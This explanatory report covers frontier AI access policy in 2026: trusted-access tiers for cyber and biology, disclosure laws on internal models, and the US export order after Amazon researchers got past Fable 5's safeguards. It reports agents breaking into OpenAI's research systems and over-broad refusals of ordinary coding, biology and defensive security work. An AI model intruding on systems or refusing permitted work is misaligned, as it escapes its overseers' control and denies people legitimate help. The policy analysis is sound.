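METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, but it had no controlled experiment to rely on, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

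METR's figure allows a rough estimate of how much research a company gains from a head start. Suppose a private model lets a company do research *s* times as fast as before, while rivals with public models work *r* times as fast. After a lag of *L* days, the company has gained (*s* − *r*) × *L* days of work at the old speed. With *s* at 1.9 and *L* at 105 days, the lag for Mythos, the gain is about 95 days if AI doesn't speed up rivals at all. If public models already raise *r* to 1.6, a number chosen only for illustration, the gain falls to about 32 days. Even that may be too high, because the 1.9 reflects everything that sped up Anthropic's work, including models anyone could buy.

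A gain of a month or so per generation would matter commercially, but rivals could still catch up. For the lead to compound as Stix and colleagues fear, *s* has to keep rising with each generation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies a possible limit in its title, though it leaves open whether the process requires such research. OpenAI's staff also complained about the agents' research judgment, and when the company asked them about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about training, which is an early sign that the limit may be weakening.

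### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does the most to regulate internal use. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the state learns more than the public does. A developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others. New York's RAISE Act follows the California law closely and takes effect in January 2027.

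The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but they send the main safety report to the EU's AI Office around the time of release, and the public may see only a summary.

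None of these laws requires a company to tell the public when its staff began using a model, or how far ahead that model is of the one on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds more broadly that most duties begin when a model is released outside the company, and that very little disclosure is mandatory before then. Stix and colleagues were more hopeful in 2025. They examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover use inside a company, though a regulator or court would first have to adopt that reading.

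For now the public depends mostly on companies to volunteer information about their internal models. Anthropic chose to publish the February date in its report on Mythos Preview. In November OpenAI began letting four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, work on its premises to check its models and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms). The assessors can publish their findings after a period for responsible disclosure. The arrangement is an improvement, but OpenAI can end it.

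### Ordinary reasons for a gap

Anthropic applied a much less strict standard when it gave Mythos Preview to its staff than when it released a similar model to the public. Staff got an early version in February after a 24-hour review, the first such review the company had done. The public waited 15 weeks for a filtered model of the same class. Some people have to use a model before its release, and the developer's staff are the obvious choice, partly because they are easier to trust than strangers. The staff also had an early version, whereas the company ran most of its published tests on the finished model.

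Another ordinary reason to hold back a new model is that it may run inefficiently and chips are scarce. This explanation gets weaker as internal use grows. If a company says it lacks the chips to serve customers while its own researchers double their use every month, it has chosen to put its researchers ahead of customers, which may be a reasonable business decision.

In 2026 OpenAI limited its own use of its strongest model, Astra, which supports the safety explanation because a company that cared only about its lead would have been slower to do so. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had broken into its research systems, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it found signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking and restricted its researchers' work with the model. Astra's share of the chips covered by the analysis fell by 59% in the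 following week. Other models took up most of the spare capacity, so research continued.

The innocent explanations would be less plausible if the lag between internal use and release grew while testing got faster, if a company kept a model for its own research long after finishing the tests, or if it barred outside assessors from anything it hadn't released. It also matters how many employees have access. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, so many employees would notice if the agents suddenly improved. The coup that Davidson and colleagues describe needs far fewer people, so a model that most of the company's own staff cannot use would be much more worrying than one that customers have to wait for.

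## Identity checks and tiered access for cybersecurity and biology

AI companies sometimes use trusted access programmes to give outsiders capabilities that are blocked for the public. The company checks who applicants are and what work they do, then loosens the safeguards for those who pass. These programmes have gone furthest in cybersecurity, where a consultant testing a bank's network and a criminal attacking it may send a model the same request, so a filter that checks only the request can't block the criminal without also blocking the consultant.

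OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher levels for customers who could show that they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program followed in mid-April, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three.

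### From application to approval

An individual applying to Anthropic's cyber verification programme needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for customers, lists different conditions for each tier.

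Defense Access covers jobs such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who earn rewards by reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer applications in two days. An organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords its programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept API keys in this tier.

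Red Team Access lets customers write exploits and attack systems whose owners have consented. Only organisations can apply, and each can enrol up to 75 people. A testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and either a recent client reference or a redacted document from a job. Every applicant must also attest to background checks on staff. Anthropic aims to review applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

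Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows 25 users per organisation.

OpenAI asks individuals for a government ID and, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check of the kind banks must run to verify who their clients are. Individuals also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present, and can't use a passkey saved on a phone instead. Organisations apply through a separate process, and OpenAI makes their answers and attestations part of the contract.

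When deciding whether to grant access, OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion could justify almost any decision. The company says a purchase or contract cannot guarantee access, so it isn't openly selling approval.

### What approval unlocks

Filters outside a model can block a request about hacking, or the model can refuse it because of its training. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, switched off the outer filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its general-purpose models. The model still refused many requests, so OpenAI trained a version called GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and offered it in a higher tier, Daybreak Red.

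OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, so Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. However, OpenAI chose advanced requests and gave no comparable figure for the routine defensive work that Blue is meant for.

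GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol did best on a harder benchmark under the standard limit of 300 turns. Red users get a model that refuses less often and is more skilled at some tasks, but not all.

By late 2026 the two companies had arranged their tiers as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
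| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Exploit writing and authorised attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models too, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
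| OpenAI, Daybreak Red with extra approval | Organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic gives approved individuals its strongest model but limits what the model will do. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its strongest models for individual Blue users, although it says it is working to loosen them for GPT-6 Astra. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for writing exploits, though OpenAI has made some exceptions.

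OpenAI says thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Even a programme of this size reaches only a small part of the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic expected to need such tools. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it refused.

Many defenders also can't afford heavy use. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits, and infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply through its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

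### Monitoring and removal

Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. In April, according to its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, it didn't accept organisations with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic stores none of their prompts or replies. It now admits such organisations if they already have an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models, but only for work on their own systems. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform, still can't join because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety alerts. Anthropic plans to let some customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage.

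Approved users still face limits. In an email reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic says that ransomware development stays blocked regardless of a customer's status, and provides a form for reporting blocks on permitted work. Anthropic also bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage in every tier. A security firm needs separate permission to use Claude on its clients' behalf. Its staff can run the model and deliver reviewed results, but no firm can yet sell a product that lets clients prompt the unlocked model.

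Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies. People it turns down can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

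A security team that has built its work around an unlocked model can therefore lose access through no fault of its own. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues for keeping open-weight models in use partly for this reason.

### Biology

Approval for cybersecurity work does not loosen Anthropic's biology filters, which were at first much broader than the company wanted. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it released the model with a broad one while it worked on the replacement. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported immediate objections from researchers whose questions were sent to a weaker model. In August, the company offered subscriptions to academic and nonprofit laboratories after checking their credentials, but it kept limits on biology and chemistry for them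 too.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a separate programme, developed with the US government, to give scientists the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1. This Life Sciences Verification Program was at first open only to people Anthropic invited, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). By late November Anthropic was accepting applications.

OpenAI has built a separate model for life sciences research, GPT-Rosalind. In April it limited the model to vetted business customers in the United States, including the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. In June it opened applications to organisations worldwide, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Request access* requires applicants to show that they do legitimate research.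 A second scheme, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers its general-purpose models. Both schemes are for organisations, so an independent biologist has fewer options than an independent security researcher.

The filters can also make research harder to repeat, because a colleague with verified access may get an answer from a different model. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record which model answered and when a switch occurred.

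### Identity checks for ordinary customers

In April 2025, well before the cyber programmes, OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models through the API. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that this would require a photo ID from a permitted country, and suggested that OpenAI wanted to block malicious developers and tie each developer to one organisation. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered organisations, not individual users. A dishonest employee could use a verified company's account without verifying their own identity.

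Anthropic extended identity checks to consumer accounts in April 2026, at first in what it called a "small number of cases". Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* says Persona, the contractor that runs the checks, also verifies ages for ChatGPT. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July covers both free and paid accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during what it calls routine integrity checks, so customers may not be able to predict when they will be asked.

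Anthropic accepts original photo IDs from most countries but refuses digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper documents. Someone waiting for a replacement passport may have no acceptable document. OpenAI excludes some regions from Daybreak without listing them on its help page.

The checks also create a sensitive record. Persona collects a template of the customer's face, which counts as biometric data. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that it looks at them itself only when necessary, such as for an appeal, and that it never trains models on them. Anthropic will share them when the law requires it. Verification also attaches a security researcher's real name to retained prompts, which may describe unfixed flaws.

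### The differential access framework

These programmes are examples of differential access, which means arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. A framework from June 2025 sets out how a developer might do this. It starts from the criticism that developers usually ask how a capability could do harm and seldom ask which defenders could use it safely. The developer should first assess what the model can do, then decide what to protect, and then judge possible users by how securely they could handle the model and how much other people depend on them.

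The developer then has three options. It can promote access by releasing a low-risk capability widely and helping defenders adopt it, for example with money or training. For riskier capabilities it can manage access through identity checks, monitoring and limits for each user. For the most dangerous, such as those that would give anyone the hacking power of a state, it can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments would have the model. Four example schemes show how the options might work:

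| Scheme | Option | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote | Many start-ups and suppliers get early access and incentives to build protective tools |
| Authorisation for researchers | Manage | Many independent researchers can generate exploits under monitoring |
| Rapid response force | Manage | A small group of major defenders gets new models to test and fix software |
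| Attack testing as a service | Deny by default | The model's owner, perhaps a government, keeps it and tests other organisations' defences |

Project Glasswing looked much like the rapid response force. The programmes of late 2026 differ importantly from the researcher scheme because Anthropic and OpenAI allow mostly organisations to use their models to write exploits.

The framework gives weak defenders less access because it requires more capable users for more dangerous models. A hospital with one overworked technician gets less access than a bank, although it may need more help. The framework proposes reaching such places through their suppliers and security contractors. OpenAI does this with a partner programme in which, it says, approved firms such as Accenture bring its cyber models into their services. The hospital has to pay or persuade a contractor to get some protection this way.

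Toh and Jain propose three tiers that sort AI systems rather than users. They take account of how independently a system acts, from answering single prompts to acquiring resources or creating other agents. A developer couldn't put a powerful system in the open tier just by calling it educational. Better safety results would loosen the terms within a tier, while a system with removable safeguards would get the narrowest terms or move up a tier. The top tier would have a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

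### Does vetting stop misuse?

Vetting can be quick for an honest applicant. Before Anthropic introduced its three tiers, the researcher who writes AppSec Santa was blocked one morning and approved by the afternoon. New firms have a harder time, because a company less than a year old and without a recognised credential does not qualify for Red Team Access. Exclusion can also hurt them commercially. The vendor Secure.com announced its acceptance in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, which suggests that approval is becoming a selling point.

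In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks make on customers. A bank learns what is normal for an account and looks for departures from it. Helton objects that a security researcher's normal work consists of commands that look malicious. He also wonders whether Anthropic is protecting the public or protecting itself from liability for a future attack.

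Neither company has published enough evidence to show how well its vetting works. Useful evidence would include the number of approved accounts caught misusing a model, the number of false applications detected, and the results of tests in which fake companies applied for access. OpenAI gave an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to US and UK government testers, but asked them to examine the model's abilities and safeguards, not whether an impostor could get approved.

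The requirements probably deter casual criminals, who are unlikely to register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. An intelligence service could do all of that, or break into the account of a firm that had already passed. A stolen Red account would give a thief a model that completes 95% of OpenAI's advanced requests instead of 1.5%, which explains why the company insists on strong account security. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

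Identity checks can't prevent accidents by honest users. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from misalignment, where a model pursues something its user did not intend. The company advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and to review an agent's actions before they take effect.

The evidence that the programmes help defenders is better. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and Google fixed the vulnerability they reported. The security company SpecterOps, an early user, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved in weeks of occasional effort. Both accounts come from OpenAI's launch announcement, so they are favourable examples, but the Chrome flaw has a public record. OpenAI argues for the programme on the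 grounds that attackers will get these abilities anyway and that defenders need them first.

Complaints about blocked work have pushed both OpenAI and Anthropic to loosen their rules. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting frequent refusals when OpenAI introduced its Blue and Red tiers. Anthropic also cut mistaken cybersecurity blocks by 60% with Fable 5.1, partly by letting the public model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. People who only need to find flaws in their own code can now do much of that work without applying for access.

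## The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by about 10pm that Friday no customer anywhere could use it. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked a model customers were already using.

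### From launch to return

On the Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the problem only as a "national security threat".

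Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. Anthropic would need a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national could use either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and heard no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another source told Reuters the government had approved the release. If so, a developer can clear a model with officials and still have access to it restricted three days after launch.

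Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. The company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). Access came back in stages:

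| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | Customers worldwide | Vetted partners |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | No customers yet | A set of US organisations |
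| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Customers worldwide | A set of US organisations, with talks about other partners continuing |

The 26 June exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in that letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), although Fable was the version with the stronger safeguards.

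### Why Americans lost the models too

US export rules cover information as well as goods. An American engineer who shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in California has, in legal terms, exported it to Canada, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule treats a release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

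Lutnick applied this idea to the use of a model. A company can roughly tell which country a customer is in from their internet connection, but that doesn't help when the rule depends on nationality. The order took effect at once, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The identity checks Anthropic had begun in April covered only a small number of cases.

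Checking every account holder would not have been enough either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign staff might reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or any program that sends requests to the API. An American bank with one Indian contractor could have put Anthropic in breach. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. But a cautious company threatened with criminal penalties, and with no time to build a nationality check, would probably have shut down access even without one.

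### The law behind the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement applies immediately, with no public rulemaking. BIS has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming specific buyers. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Brian Egan writes that this type of letter is not new but the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

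Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

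Whether either ground covers the order depends on what Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026) considers three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The first is the model's weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some of the company's foreign employees and none of its ordinary customers. The second is dangerous outputs, on the theory that instructions for a cyberattack are information needed to use a controlled item. This could justify blocking certain answers, but Commerce could justify blocking all answers only by showing that Anthropic's filters don't work. The third is access to the running model. The order stopped this access, but the legal case for controlling it is the weakest of the three.

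BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website in June, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival rebuild a model from enough answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, recover the source code from it. Congress also seems to have thought the law didn't cover remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter.

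The order's geographical scope is also hard to defend. The military intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, while the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Commerce could in principle have added the models to its public list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had disowned in 2025.

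Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's interagency and public notice process, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would make it lift the order. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

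Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over the order on 23 June. The firm employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, and it claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which made the case much less urgent but did not settle whether the order had been lawful.

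### The dispute over the jailbreak

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how much that mattered and about how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, publicly made the government's case. He said the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but he had refused. A person briefed on the calls denied this to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had demanded the model's removal on the first call without giving details of what was wrong with it.

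Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the flaws found as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said that it sets its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique had bypassed the filters only for requests within that margin.

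These are the company's own tests, and it had a great deal of money at stake, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions. The government has published no technical evidence for its position.

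Officials still had reason to take any bypass seriously, because only Fable's safeguards, which included training, monitoring and filters, kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills. A developer that calls a bypass minor within hours of hearing about it may also be wrong, since a method that reaches harmless material might later reach something worse. But a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because its terms would have let an American criminal keep using the method. The order dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't apply the ban to foreigners alone.

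A second worry fits the legal grounds better. Semafor reports that US officials were concerned about partners that had access to Mythos and close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would explain why Lutnick wrote about diversion to foreign military intelligence, but not why he took Fable away from everyone else.

Personal relations also played a part. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes clashes between Anthropic and the administration. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might simply be a change of attitude that left "everyone" feeling "safe, secure and happy", a standard that no developer could test a model against before launch.

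### What Anthropic agreed to and what Commerce kept

In a letter of 30 June seen by Reuters, Lutnick gave three commitments by Anthropic as the basis for lifting the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

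According to Anthropic's more detailed account, it promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It offered to help develop a voluntary industry standard.

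Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also sent a larger number of ordinary coding and debugging requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints within days that Fable had become worse at coding and was refusing basic biology questions. Anthropic says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers already thought that of the old safeguards, the new filter can't be the whole reason for the policy change.

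Anthropic had never promised to stop every jailbreak, so Commerce must have accepted some remaining risk, but it did not publish how much. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak method adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things.

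### Reactions at home and abroad

American companies worried mainly about the precedent. The government had just set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models in an executive order of 2 June, which ruled out mandatory licensing. The law firm HSF Kramer asks in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary such a review can be after the export order. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the letter amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. Pete Hegseth, whose Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, welcomed the export order.

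Anthropic objected to the process but not to the government's power to restrict models. Days before the letter, Amodei had written that government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

The shutdown was a practical loss for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was still testing. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cut-off another wake-up call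 for Europe.

Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance drove foreign customers to look for other suppliers. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, expects similar damage and counts 46 countries already spending public money on their own AI. Anton Leicht was more doubtful about these countries' prospects. He told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to worry Washington.

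### What a government can switch off

Public access ended less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. The government needed neither a court order nor technical control over the model, because Anthropic chose to obey and ran Fable on servers that it or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but every existing copy would have kept working. Commerce also could not switch off Kimi K2.7 with an order to an American company, although Anthropic's evidence indicated that Kimi could do what had alarmed officials.

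State policy is the best explanation for this restriction. Access depended on nationality, the terms changed during negotiations, and officials chose which institutions got Mythos back. There is less sign of exclusive control, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout and the government lifted the restriction in under three weeks. But the government showed that it could impose such a restriction in an afternoon, on evidence it did not share, and it reserved the right to do so again.

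The government's influence also outlasted the licence requirement. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could regain access to Mythos 5.

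## The US government's part in choosing who gets new models first

Officials were trying to influence who could use Mythos well before the export order. In late April 2026 they told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. They cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and others in the administration believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with the government.

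About a month later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced an even larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations. Either officials had changed their minds or their opposition didn't bind the company. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a formal part in choosing who gets new models first.

### The executive order of 2 June

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to build a system for handling the most capable models. They had to develop a classified test of how well a model can hack and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer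 might therefore learn how its own model was assessed, but outsiders can't check whether a rival's similar model was treated the same way.

The NSA was among the organisations with access to Mythos in the spring, according to The Decoder. In August it wanted access to "all" AI models, and its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

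The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. It can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days end when a model is released to "other trusted partners", which would normally happen before the public release, though news reports usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. The public could therefore wait for the government's 30 days and then for however long the partners have the model to themselves, which the order does not limit. The government had considered a longer period for itself, since leaked accounts of a draft mentioned 90 days (ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before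 they go public*).

The order gives little guidance on who should be a trusted partner. Early access should "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", a standard that a power company, a bank or almost any large software firm could meet. To widen access, another part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

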